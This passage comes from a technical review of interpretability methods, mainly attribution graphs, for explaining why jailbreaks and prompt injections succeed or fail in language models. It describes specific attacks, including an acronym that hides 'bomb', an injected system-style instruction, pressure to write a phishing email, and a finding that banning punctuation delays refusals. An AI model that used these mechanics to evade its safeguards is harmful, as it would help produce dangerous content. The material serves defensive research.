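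Partial construction can also miss a single concentrated source. Suppose the 200 weak nodes are positions in an agent's transcript, and all get their entire input from one feature on an injected instruction. In the full graph, that feature has an influence of 40%, more than any other node. With a budget of 20 nodes, the adaptive algorithm explores the five strong nodes first. If each of these has three inputs with an influence above 0.2%, those 15 inputs use up the rest of the budget. The algorithm then explores none of the weak nodes, so the feature never appears in the partial graph.

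### Grouping before pruning

The result changes if the researcher groups the examples before ranking the nodes. A single group of all 200 examples has 40% of the influence and ranks first, and the five strong nodes have the rest. Smaller groups can also work. With ten topics of 20 examples, each topic would have 4% of the influence, and all 15 nodes would fit under the cap of 20.

Ameisen and colleagues already group nodes into supernodes, but they do it after pruning, to make the graph readable. In their acronym prompt, for instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later nodes. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they add up the inputs from all members of the source group and average the result over the target group, giving more weight to target nodes that get more of their input from outside their own group. If each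 of 200 examples supplies 0.2% of a later feature's input, the edge from the whole group is 40%.

Influence scores ignore signs, so their sum can overstate a group's net effect. If half of the examples push towards the harmful reply and half push against it with equal strength, their scores still add up to 40 points although their net effect is zero. With random signs, the net effect would typically be around 3 points. A researcher should therefore also add up the signed edges before concluding that the examples acted together. If the group includes nodes on the same path, the sum also counts the influence they share more than once.

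The choice of groups depends on a guess about what belongs together. Kim and colleagues found that filler text alone sometimes worked, so one check would be to compare the harmful examples with filler of the same length. If the filler gets as much influence as the examples, the content of the examples is probably not what matters.

Grouping nodes after tracing them doesn't reduce the compute needed to build the graph. In principle, a researcher could trace a whole group with a single backward pass from a weighted sum of its features, because the frozen model is linear. But positive and negative effects from the same source would then cancel. A researcher could also average activations over whole turns before tracing.

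### How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

These rankings are useful only if influence in the graph reflects importance in the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This is good support for ranking nodes by all their paths to the output.

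The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from a related test on pairs of features. In the plotted prompts, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

However, these tests kept the attention patterns fixed. An edge between two features almost has to match the result of the intervention, because both come from the same linear calculation. The tests therefore mainly check indirect effects, where changing one feature alters a second, which alters a third. They also can't detect a feature's effect on what the model attends to.

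Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the 18-layer network and its local replacement model, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders.

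This compounding depends on the number of layers between cause and effect, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily make it worse. For long attacks, a bigger limitation is that the tests removed only one feature at a time. If 200 examples contribute equally, removing any one should change almost nothing, and a ranking could predict this correctly without showing what all 200 do together. An investigator would have to remove whole groups and compare the effect with the group's total, and the two may well differ. In the Crescendo experiment by Russinovich and colleagues, the attack still succeeded after they deleted the sentence that had seemed to contribute most.

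### The time it takes to read a graph

A person still has to interpret the pruned graph. This takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anthropic expected that scaling to thousands of words would require improving the method and perhaps using AI to help interpret the results.

Later estimates are similar. Patel and colleagues give one to two researcher-hours per graph, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives about two hours for an experienced reader. Patel and colleagues took their figure from an Anthropic paper, and Birardi and Paulo took theirs from a panel discussion that included Anthropic researchers, so these figures are not independent evidence.

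At two hours per graph, explaining a 200-token harmful reply one token at a time would take 400 hours. A longer prompt doesn't have to increase that time if the researcher always prunes to the same number of nodes, but those nodes may then cover a smaller share of the computation.

### Automated grouping

Sorting nodes into supernodes and naming them takes up much of the time spent reading a graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Several teams have since automated the work on short prompts.

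Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to four or five short "probe prompts", which a language model writes about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then sort the features by where they are most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that peaks just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. For the Dallas question, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, giving a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features, and keeping more features tends to raise both scores.

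Their interventions are better evidence that the groups mean something. They suppressed the groups for one US state and amplified those for another, and the model then named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. When they changed random features instead, with the same number in each layer, the rate was 0.7%. Results varied by subject, from 77.8% for questions about books to 18.9% for paintings. These rates count the best result from several combinations of groups and steering strengths, but the random features had the same advantage.

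Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with the most influential nodes in the graph. With Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, changing the groups redirected the answer for 40 states. Changing the most influential nodes, chosen regardless of meaning, worked for at most six states, even with about 100 features. A pruned graph can therefore keep the highest-scoring nodes without making clear which concept decides the answer.

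In three of the four subject areas, random changes suppressed the original answer more than changes to the labelled groups did, although they rarely led the model to the intended new answer. The same could happen with refusals. An investigator who removes some features and sees a refusal disappear would need to try removing random features too before concluding that the chosen ones produced the refusal.

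Arora and colleagues cluster neurons by their "attribution profiles", which record how much each input token contributes to a neuron and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. Neurons in a cluster must be similar in both respects. Language models then describe each cluster. On hand-made groups from a version of the Dallas question, these descriptions predicted input effects about as well as a human expert's descriptions did, and predicted output effects better.

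They also applied the system to a jailbreak a few sentences long, in which a user in a hurry gets harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced over 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. According to a language-model judge, the original prompt produced harmful advice in 28% of 50 attempts. When they switched off a cluster labelled as a safety redirect, the rate rose to 88%. It rose to 90% when they doubled the activity of a cluster that responds to the user's complaint about earlier advice.

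Some of the other labels were misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate of harmful advice to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, the opposite of what the names suggest. The interventions also did some general damage. With the safety redirect switched off, 21% of replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The clusters can help an investigator find what to test, but the labels alone don't reliably explain why the jailbreak works.

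Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text samples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features. The method produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 two-step questions.

They also compared their automatic groups with the human-made groups in 15 annotated graphs. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. It picked correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. The automatic method has an advantage in this test because it sorts features by their descriptions. When the task was to recognise text that activates the group's features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

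Labelling cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. At the same rate, a graph of 7,500 feature nodes would cost around $8, and the 2.35 million feature nodes of an unpruned 10,000-token prompt around $2,400. Label quality may be a harder problem than cost, because on arithmetic prompts the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. They could also be too coarse for refusals, since Ameisen and colleagues mention dozens of gradations among refusal features.

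All three teams used prompts of a few sentences at most, and their methods would probably behave differently on a many-shot attack. Arora and colleagues compare input contributions token by token. Two neurons that have the same function in different examples draw on different tokens, so they could end up in separate clusters. Patel and colleagues ignore a feature's position, so their method would tend to merge the same feature across all the examples. That would help when evidence is spread across many examples, but the investigator would no longer see which examples it came from.

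Probe prompting relies on short texts that imitate the structure and length of the original prompt, and it isn't clear what those texts would look like for a conversation with 256 examples. For longer contexts, Birardi and Paulo suggest an AI agent with a limited budget that would use earlier results to choose which text to test next. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use several agents to answer plain-language questions about a model by following the edges of an attribution graph. Such a system could reduce the hours of reading, but it could follow only the edges that pruning had kept.

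## Case studies of short jailbreaks and injections

When an attack is a few sentences long, researchers can trace most of the graph and test their findings on the model. The most detailed study of such an attack gives a fairly convincing account of why the model began to comply and then stopped. Other cases show that the method can fail even when the context is short.

### A request that the model recognised late

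*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a jailbreak that partly works on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user gives a phrase whose initials spell "bomb", asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one, and demands an immediate answer. The model writes the word, gives a sentence of instructions, and then refuses to continue.

For comparison, they also traced the model's refusal of the plain request. In that graph, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant together activate features for harmful requests and for refusals. The refusal features promote "I", the word that usually starts Claude's refusals.

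The graph for the first word of the jailbroken reply has no such chain. Separate paths each take the first letter of one word in the phrase and promote an output with that letter in the right place. The paths meet only at the output, so the model never forms an internal representation of the whole word before writing it. Its output probabilities gave it about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, which fits this account.

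After writing the word, the model could have refused, but it continued. The graphs for the next few words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. They couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed inactive, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the activations of likely features directly. Two were weakly active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain request. This suggested that the model had represented the topic but had not connected it to the request for instructions, a step that depends on attention.

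To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. More general "bomb" features raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, and never made it the most likely outcome at any strength they tried. This contrast supports their explanation. But because the feature was activated so strongly, the result shows that the missing connection would have been enough to trigger a refusal, not that its absence was the only cause. The edit also worked only when they let the attention patterns change, and an attribution graph holds those fixed.

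The model then became harder to stop as its sentence went on. After it wrote an opening phrase that named the task, the "making a bomb" features were about 80% as strong as on the plain request, yet the model had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. One word into the instructions, around 30% of completions still avoided giving real details. Once it had named the first ingredient, the model would very probably keep listing ingredients until the sentence or clause ended, which Lindsey and colleagues found by checking each plausible alternative word by hand.

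The model began its refusal with "However" at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features for harmful requests and "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops, together promote that word. Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero. The model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly with "I" when they froze attention patterns, but it kept complying when they let attention change.

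The second result is closer to the real model's behavior, and it means that the "new sentence" features act mainly through attention, which the graph leaves out. Changing the prompt to ask the model not to use punctuation made the attack somewhat more effective, as one would expect if the model tends to refuse at sentence boundaries.

Explaining this prompt of fewer than 30 words took graphs of several output tokens, a comparison with a refused request, a manual search for inactive features and a series of interventions. The details of the explanation are also specific to the prompt. With one word of the phrase replaced by another with the same initial, the model refused with high probability soon after naming the task.

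Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to pin down, and it covers many kinds of prompts, including poetry and arithmetic. Their published cases are successes, and they believe even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The rate could well be lower for long attacks, because there are more points at which tracing can fail.

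### When error nodes hide the path

The Anthropic team that developed the method describes a failure on another short prompt. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, with the key words scrambled and irregularly capitalised, and the model refused. The graph showed refusal features at the start of the assistant's turn, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

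This happens because a transcoder has a limited number of features and learns them by reducing its average error on its training text. It is therefore less likely to learn features for rare patterns, which barely affect that average. Scrambled words break into token sequences that seldom occur in normal text, so the MLP outputs at those positions probably differ from those the transcoder learned to reproduce. The features then reconstruct these outputs badly, and the remainder goes into error nodes. The model must have recovered some of the meaning, since it refused, but the features did not capture how.

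The "bomb" prompt also hid its subject, but it used ordinary words and sentences, which the transcoder had features for. So the problem seems to come more from the unusual form of the text than from the concealment.

The transcoder's training data can also leave gaps at the other end of the path. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model learns from before it is trained to be an assistant. A public transcoder trained on web text could therefore miss the features a jailbreak investigator most needs. Long attacks may have both problems, because hundreds of invented dialogues or a transcript full of tool output look little like a typical web page.

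### An injection and a short conversation on small open models

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* reports graphs from two small open-weight models. The first, Qwen3-4B, received a prompt of about 20 words that asked it to read a document containing a line styled as a system instruction. The line contained a question about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, a sensitive topic for a model developed in China, and an instruction to start the answer with "OK". The model refused to answer the same question when asked directly, but with the document it gave a partial answer that avoided the events themselves.

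The two most likely first tokens were "OK" and "I", and here "I" began a refusal. The graph contained features related to agreement, regret, and unethical or illegal acts. When Zenity Labs tripled the activations of the "regret" group, which was active on the last token before the reply, the model refused outright. When they doubled the activations of five features on the word "OK" inside the document, the model described the events in full. They chose these five for their strong edges to the output or to late features that affect it, although some features in that cluster had no clear meaning.

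These interventions are good evidence that the chosen features can change the answer in either direction, but weaker evidence about the path the model normally takes, because Zenity Labs kept attention patterns frozen throughout. In the Haiku study, freezing attention reversed the result of an intervention. The prompt is also an unusual example of an injection. The user's only task for the model was to read the document, so following the instruction inside it did not clearly go against the user's wishes. The graph is therefore more informative about a politically sensitive refusal than about how a model confuses data with instructions.

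The second model, Gemma2-2B-it, received a three-message conversation of just over 50 words. The user asked for an email that would trick someone into giving up a password, a prewritten assistant message refused, and the user replied with a string of demands to ignore laws and risks. The model then wrote the phishing email. Its graph still contained many features related to cybersecurity and illegal activity, and Zenity Labs suggest monitoring for such features even when the model complies. They reported no intervention for this case, so it isn't known whether those features affected the reply. A monitor would also need a low false-alarm rate, because the same features are presumably active when someone asks how to recognise a phishing email.

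In some graphs, Zenity Labs found clear input features near the prompt and clear output features near the reply, but no clear path between them. The scores of the unpruned graphs help explain this. Completeness was 0.87 for both Qwen and Gemma, but replacement was 0.45 for Qwen and 0.60 for Gemma. Completeness measures how much of the input to individual nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes, while replacement counts only paths with no error nodes from start to finish. Losses at each step compound, so a graph can have high completeness and still lose most of the connection between prompt and output. If 13% of the input at every step came from error nodes, only 0.87⁶, or about 43%, of the influence would remain after six steps.

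Zenity Labs found that prompt length limited them less than they expected, apart from the time it takes to analyse a graph. This isn't surprising, since their prompts were 20 to 50 words long. They also warn that replacement scores may fall as prompts grow longer and less like the transcoder's training data, which would widen the gap in the middle of the path.

### Comparing 30 attacks with harmless prompts

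A single case can't show whether successful attacks have anything in common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs from Llama-2-7B-chat for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack. The attacks included instructions to ignore earlier rules, role-play, and prompts that drifted from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

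They matched the features in each pair of graphs by similarity and calculated four measures. Graph deviation is 1 − 2m/(c + a), where m is the number of matched nodes and c and a are the numbers of nodes in the harmless and attacked graphs. "Safety suppression" counts features that lose more than half of their activation under attack, and "attack emergence" counts features with no match in the harmless graph. Path rerouting uses the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph. Each path's weight is the product of its edges, and the measure is the average relative change in that weight:

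R(p) = |A(p, attack) − A(p, harmless)| / A(p, harmless).

Only path rerouting had a significant correlation with success.

| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

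Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute computation and leave the safety features in place. They also write that only the interval for path rerouting excludes zero, but the intervals they report for graph deviation and safety suppression exclude it too. With so few successful jailbreaks, neither the intervals nor the p-values are very reliable.

The graphs are a bigger problem. The main graphs cover only layers 0 to 5 of the model's 32 because of memory limits. Each layer's transcoder has 4,096 features, whereas Anthropic used 30 million in total for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoders for layers 3 and 5 explain only 21% and 44% of the variance in the outputs they imitate. Wagle and colleagues report that their replacement model agrees with the original on 99.2% of top tokens, but they measured this after adding the transcoders' errors back, so this figure is little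 evidence about the features.

The edges also connect features only at the same token position, from one layer to the next, so the graphs don't show attention moving information between positions. A prompt that leads from cooking through chemistry to explosives presumably works by combining words at different positions, which no path in these graphs can show. For an attack spread over many turns, such a graph would miss every connection between the turns.

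When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to layers 0 to 15, the correlation for path rerouting fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). They attribute the drop to poor transcoders in layer 3 and layers 5 to 10, and maintain that the original result holds within a part of the model that the transcoders reconstruct well. But the original range also includes layers 3 and 5. The 30 pairs' rerouting scores were also essentially uncorrelated between the two runs (−0.059). If path rerouting were a stable property of an attack, we would expect at least some agreement.

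Wagle and colleagues also ran 500 more pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded, ten times as many as in the first set. The two prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no features in common. Graph deviation was close to its maximum for every pair, and path rerouting was exactly zero for all 500. They explain that the software compares only paths found in both graphs, and here there were none. Under the paper's formula, a path that disappears under attack should score about 1. Because the software scores what looks like the most extreme rerouting possible as zero, the larger set can neither confirm nor refute the first result.

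### What four successes can support

All four successful attacks came from a group of 11 prompts that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. In this group, the successes scored between 0.88 and 1.49 on path rerouting and the failures scored 0.67 or less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. If scores were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest scores only once in 330 times. But Wagle and colleagues defined the group after seeing which attacks worked, and added one success that their keyword rules had put elsewhere. The average and spread they report for all 30 pairs also imply that at least one failed attack outside the group scored above 0.8.

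The result depends heavily on how individual replies are judged. The reply to the highest-scoring attack (1.49) began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, and the reply to another successful attack began with the model saying what it "must point" out. Both could be the start of a refusal. Wagle and colleagues generated only ten tokens in the main runs, but they report that the replies continue with technical content. If they had counted the highest-scoring attack as a failure, the main finding would not have been significant, with a correlation of about 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.09, based on the published averages.

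Wagle and colleagues then tried to stop the four successful attacks by setting the three most strongly emerged features in each to zero, but all four attacks still worked. They infer that jailbreaks spread their effects over many redundant features, but four tests are too few to establish this. An intervention that worked half the time would fail all four tests about 6% of the time. In one case, the graph had only three emerged features, and removing all of them changed nothing, which suggests that the attack didn't depend on the features counted as emerged. The abstract's statements about several models and successful interventions don't match these experiments.

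The appendix has grids of all 32 layers for three prompts: one harmless, one failed attack and one successful attack. The successful attack differs most from the other two in layers 10 to 20, with a dense block of active features at layer 10, and more of its tokens have edges to the output. This is a useful hint about where to look, but some of the difference may come from the topic, because the harmless prompt and the failed attack contain the same request about baking a cake, while the successful attack is about cooking and chemistry.

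The study gives a reason to test path changes on a larger set of closely matched prompts, with better transcoders and edges between tokens. It doesn't establish that jailbreaks work by rerouting, even in this model.

### Measuring the refusal signal directly

The finding on safety suppression seems to conflict with the common view that jailbreaks weaken a model's internal signs of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) support that view, reporting that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of how harmful a prompt is. The choice of baseline may explain the disagreement. Wagle and colleagues compared each attack with a harmless request, on which refusal features should be inactive. An inactive feature can't lose half of its activation, so their measure mostly counts features for things like recipes. Detecting a suppressed refusal requires a comparison with a harmful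 request that the model refuses.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the He and colleagues who traced generated code), uses such a baseline. The study, for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, covers five Llama and Vicuna models and seven kinds of jailbreak. It calculates how much each attention head's output directly raises the logit of a refusing token, such as "Sorry", compared with an agreeing one, such as "Sure", but doesn't build attribution graphs. A few heads stand out. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which Wagle and colleagues also used, the strongest refusal head is in layer 21 and the strongest affirmation head is in layer 26. The main graphs of Wagle and colleagues stop at layer 5, so they include neither head.

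He and colleagues scaled each head's signal so that the refusal head scores 1 on plainly harmful prompts and the affirmation head scores 1 on safe ones. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten request inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
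| CodeChameleon (request posed as code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated prompt templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PAIR (prompts refined by other models) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GCG (suffix optimised with gradients) | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The attacks vary more than their summary suggests, which is that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens affirmation. DeepInception almost removes the refusal signal. PAIR and GCG leave it at full strength and add a strong affirmation signal. AutoDAN barely changes the affirmation head. An investigator who expected every jailbreak to work by suppressing refusal would misread several of these attacks.

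An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens* by He, Xu and colleagues (2024), also followed the signals through whole replies. With a DeepInception prompt, the refusal signal stayed low throughout. With an AutoDAN prompt, the signal was strong at first and the model began to refuse, but then the signal faded and the model helped. This is the reverse of the Haiku case, where the model complied and then refused. In both the AutoDAN and Haiku cases, a graph of the first output token alone would miss the change that decided the outcome.

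The evidence covers far more prompts and models than the graph studies do, but it is shallower. The method picks heads by their direct effect on the output, which favours late layers, and it doesn't trace what caused a head's signal to change. He et al. also trained a classifier to tell safe from harmful prompts by the model's internal state. Across the five models, the correlation between how safe the classifier rated an attack and how far the two heads had shifted was between 0.64 and 0.79, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

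### Finding a refusal that did not happen

An attention head's signal has a value on every prompt, so He and colleagues could see that the refusal signal was missing. A default attribution graph leaves out inactive features, whose outgoing edges are all zero. It shows the sources that suppressed those features only if the sources also affect something else.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they have to know which one, and almost all of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt. Anthropic's researchers suggest automatically searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing one other feature would activate them. But if several features can each suppress a refusal feature on their own, removing one of them would leave the refusal feature inactive.

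It is more practical to pair the attack with a similar request that the model refuses, as Lindsey and colleagues did to find the two weakly active features in the "bomb" prompt. The investigator can then compare the inputs to the same refusal feature in both versions. If a source has activation a and linear effect w in the refused prompt, and a′ and w′ in the attack, its edge changes by

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w).

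The first term comes from a change in the source's activation, which the investigator can trace further back. The second comes from a change in the source's linear effect, which depends on attention patterns and normalisation.

In the invented lock example, raising the activation of "school lesson" from 3.0 to 5.0 changed its edge by 2.0 × −0.4 = −0.8. This pushed the "dangerous request" feature below its threshold, and the graph can help explain why "school lesson" became stronger. Suppose instead that the activation of "school lesson" stays at 3.0, but the model's attention to the "lock" token falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The linear effect of "lock" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so its edge changes by 4.0 × −0.3 = −1.2. The "dangerous request" feature again becomes inactive, but the graph can't explain the change in attention. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model in the Haiku jailbreak failed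 to connect the topic with the request, and this failure would show up mainly in the second term.

When the attack is a whole conversation, the investigator also has to choose a refused version to compare it with. Deleting the earlier turns shortens the context, which may itself affect refusals. Replacing them with harmless turns of the same length avoids this, but the model's replies would then change too. Keeping the original replies would give the model text it would not have written after the new questions. Each version tests a different explanation, and a feature that differs in one comparison may not differ in another.

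Longer conversations also have many more nodes to compare. A 5,000-token conversation has about 1.2 million active feature nodes, while a 30-token prompt has about 7,000. Most of the differences between two conversations would reflect their subject matter. Even with short prompts, matching can fail badly when the two have little in common, as the 500 extra pairs of Wagle and colleagues show.

Keeping the final message identical in both versions and comparing only the features on its tokens can limit the problem. A 20-token message would have about 4,700 active feature nodes in each version, all at matching positions. Attention brings information from the earlier turns into these tokens, so a refusal feature that is active in only one version should be fairly easy to find.

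Finding which turns suppressed it is harder. With nine earlier turns, there are 512 combinations of turns to keep or remove. Removing them one at a time takes only nine tests but could miss turns that substitute for each other, as the sentences did in the Crescendo experiment.

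## Experiments with graphs built from whole turns

Someone investigating a long conversation often wants to know which turn mattered, and a token-level graph gives far more detail than that question needs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe features that stand for whole turns and use them as nodes in attribution graphs. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic asks readers to treat results in this series like early experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

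### Features learned from a turn's average

An ordinary SAE reads the residual stream at one token position, so a turn of 500 tokens gives 500 lists of active features. Der and colleagues average the residual stream over all the tokens in one user or assistant turn and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. Each turn, whatever its length, then has a single list of about 128 active features.

Averaging over a turn preserves signals that are constant throughout it and weakens those that appear on only a few tokens. In a hypothetical 200-token turn, a direction for "dangerous topic" has strength 5 on every token, and one for the word "lock" has strength 20 on two tokens. After averaging, the topic direction has strength 5 and the word direction has 0.2. An SAE trained on such averages has a limited number of features and gains little by using them for single words.

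The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real chat conversations. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The strongest per-token features described digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature described wrong answers to number puzzles. Someone investigating a jailbreak would hope to find a similar feature, such as one for complying with a harmful request and not just for the words in it.

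Der and colleagues tested the features in two ways. In a matching test, they gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's features and asked it to pick the right turn out of ten. In a coverage test, they gave it two lists of descriptions and asked which described the turn more completely. They first had to pool the per-token features over each turn, either by summing each feature's activations or by taking the highest one.

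| Features | Correct matches | Average win rate for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, highest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, summed | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, highest activation | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The results fit the arithmetic above. A turn is easiest to recognise by its rare words, but averaging discards them. This matters to an investigator because the decisive part of an attack may be a few unusual words.

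The nested SAE in the table is designed to keep both kinds of information. It reads individual tokens, and all 32,768 of its features together reconstruct each token's activation. Half of them must also reconstruct the turn's average on their own. Its normalised error on individual tokens is only slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's (0.167 compared with 0.162). Its coverage was poor, perhaps because about 99% of its top features came from the turn-level half, so in practice it described turns with half as many features.

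Language models wrote the feature descriptions and turn summaries, and also judged the comparisons. The coverage result depends on how the judge was set up. In three set-ups, turn-averaged features beat per-token features in between 68% and 84% of head-to-head comparisons. In a fourth, Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, and the win rate was 50.6%, about what chance would give. The advantage of turn-averaged features is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

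Feature descriptions can also mislead. Der and colleagues compared the model's replies when told to invent facts with its replies when told to admit uncertainty. The turn-averaged feature that stood out most was 45 times more active on the invented replies, yet its description was about declining to make predictions, so anyone who read that description in a graph would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

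### How an edge between turns works

For the graphs, Der and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of the same model. A node is one feature at one layer in one turn. The edge from a source feature A to a target feature B is

W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) × Σ_t α(A,t) × (d_A · g_t),

where the sum runs over the tokens t of the source turn and

- |T_A| is the number of tokens in the source turn;
- α(A,t) is the activation of A at token t;
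- d_A is A's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, which is the direction that A adds to the residual stream;
- g_t is the gradient of B's mean pre-activation with respect to the residual stream at token t.

The product d_A · g_t is therefore the effect on B of adding one unit of A at token t. The gradient averages over the target turn in the same way:

g_t = (1/|T_B|) × Σ_s J(t→s)ᵀ d_B,

where s runs over the tokens of the target turn and J(t→s) holds the derivatives of the residual stream at s and the target layer with respect to the residual stream at t and the source layer. (The printed formula uses B's decoder direction here, although an SAE calculates pre-activations with its encoder.)

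For per-token and nested features, α varies across tokens, but turn-averaged features have the same α for every token, so their edge is the activation times the average effect. The numbers in this example are invented, and both features have a mean activation of 2.0 over a four-token turn.

| Token | Effect of one unit on B | Turn-averaged activation | Per-token activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
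| 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Edge** | | **0.4** | **0.8** |

The per-token edge is twice as large because the feature is active on the token that affects B most. The turn-averaged edge does not depend on where in the turn the feature was active.

Der and colleagues divide by the length of the source turn so that edges don't depend on how long turns are. This works if the model gives each token about the same attention in long and short turns. But if a 20-token message and a 2,000-token tool result have the same total effect on a later turn, the tool result's edge is a hundred times smaller, and pruning would tend to remove it. In attacks on agents, the long tool result may contain the attacker's text.

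### Fewer nodes, but equally long passes

For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, the largest possible number of turn-level feature nodes is

10 turns × 4 layers × 128 features = 5,120,

compared with 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 for a per-token graph. The ratio is simply the average length of a turn, here 25 tokens, and the number of possible edges falls by its square, 625. The saving grows with longer turns. At 500 tokens per turn, ten turns still give 5,120 nodes, but a per-token graph would have 2.56 million.

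The number of backward passes falls in proportion to the number of nodes, but each pass still has to cover the whole context. In the notation used earlier, the total cost for T turns and n tokens is about

512T × (c₁n + c₂n²).

If the turns get longer but their number stays the same, the compute needed grows only as fast as that of a single pass. If the conversation grows by adding turns of the same length, T grows with n, and the growth in compute is still between quadratic and cubic, though the total is smaller than for a per-token graph by a constant factor equal to the length of a turn. The attention patterns take the same amount of memory in both kinds of graph.

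Many-shot jailbreaks also need a different unit, because attackers usually send the whole prompt as one message. A turn-level graph would represent that message with at most 512 nodes and could not separate the examples. An investigator could average over each example instead. For the 33,000-token prompt with 128 examples, this would give about 65,500 nodes and a dense matrix of 17 GB, compared with 16.9 million nodes for a per-token graph at the same four layers. The matrix would fit on one large GPU, but computing the full graph would take about 65,500 passes, each over 33,000 tokens.

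### A conversation that slid from refusal into repetition

The most relevant test for jailbreaks is a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the model first refused, later complied, and finally produced degenerate, repetitive text. The unpruned turn-level graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. The node count is slightly below the cap of 7,500 feature nodes that Hanna and Ameisen used for prompts of a sentence or two.

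Fourteen turns with 128 features at each of four layers would give 7,168 of the graph's 7,239 nodes. The other 71 match one error node per turn and layer, one embedding node per turn and one output node. The graph has close to the maximum number of edges possible when edges run only to later layers and never to earlier turns. Averaging therefore made the graph much smaller but didn't make it sparse.

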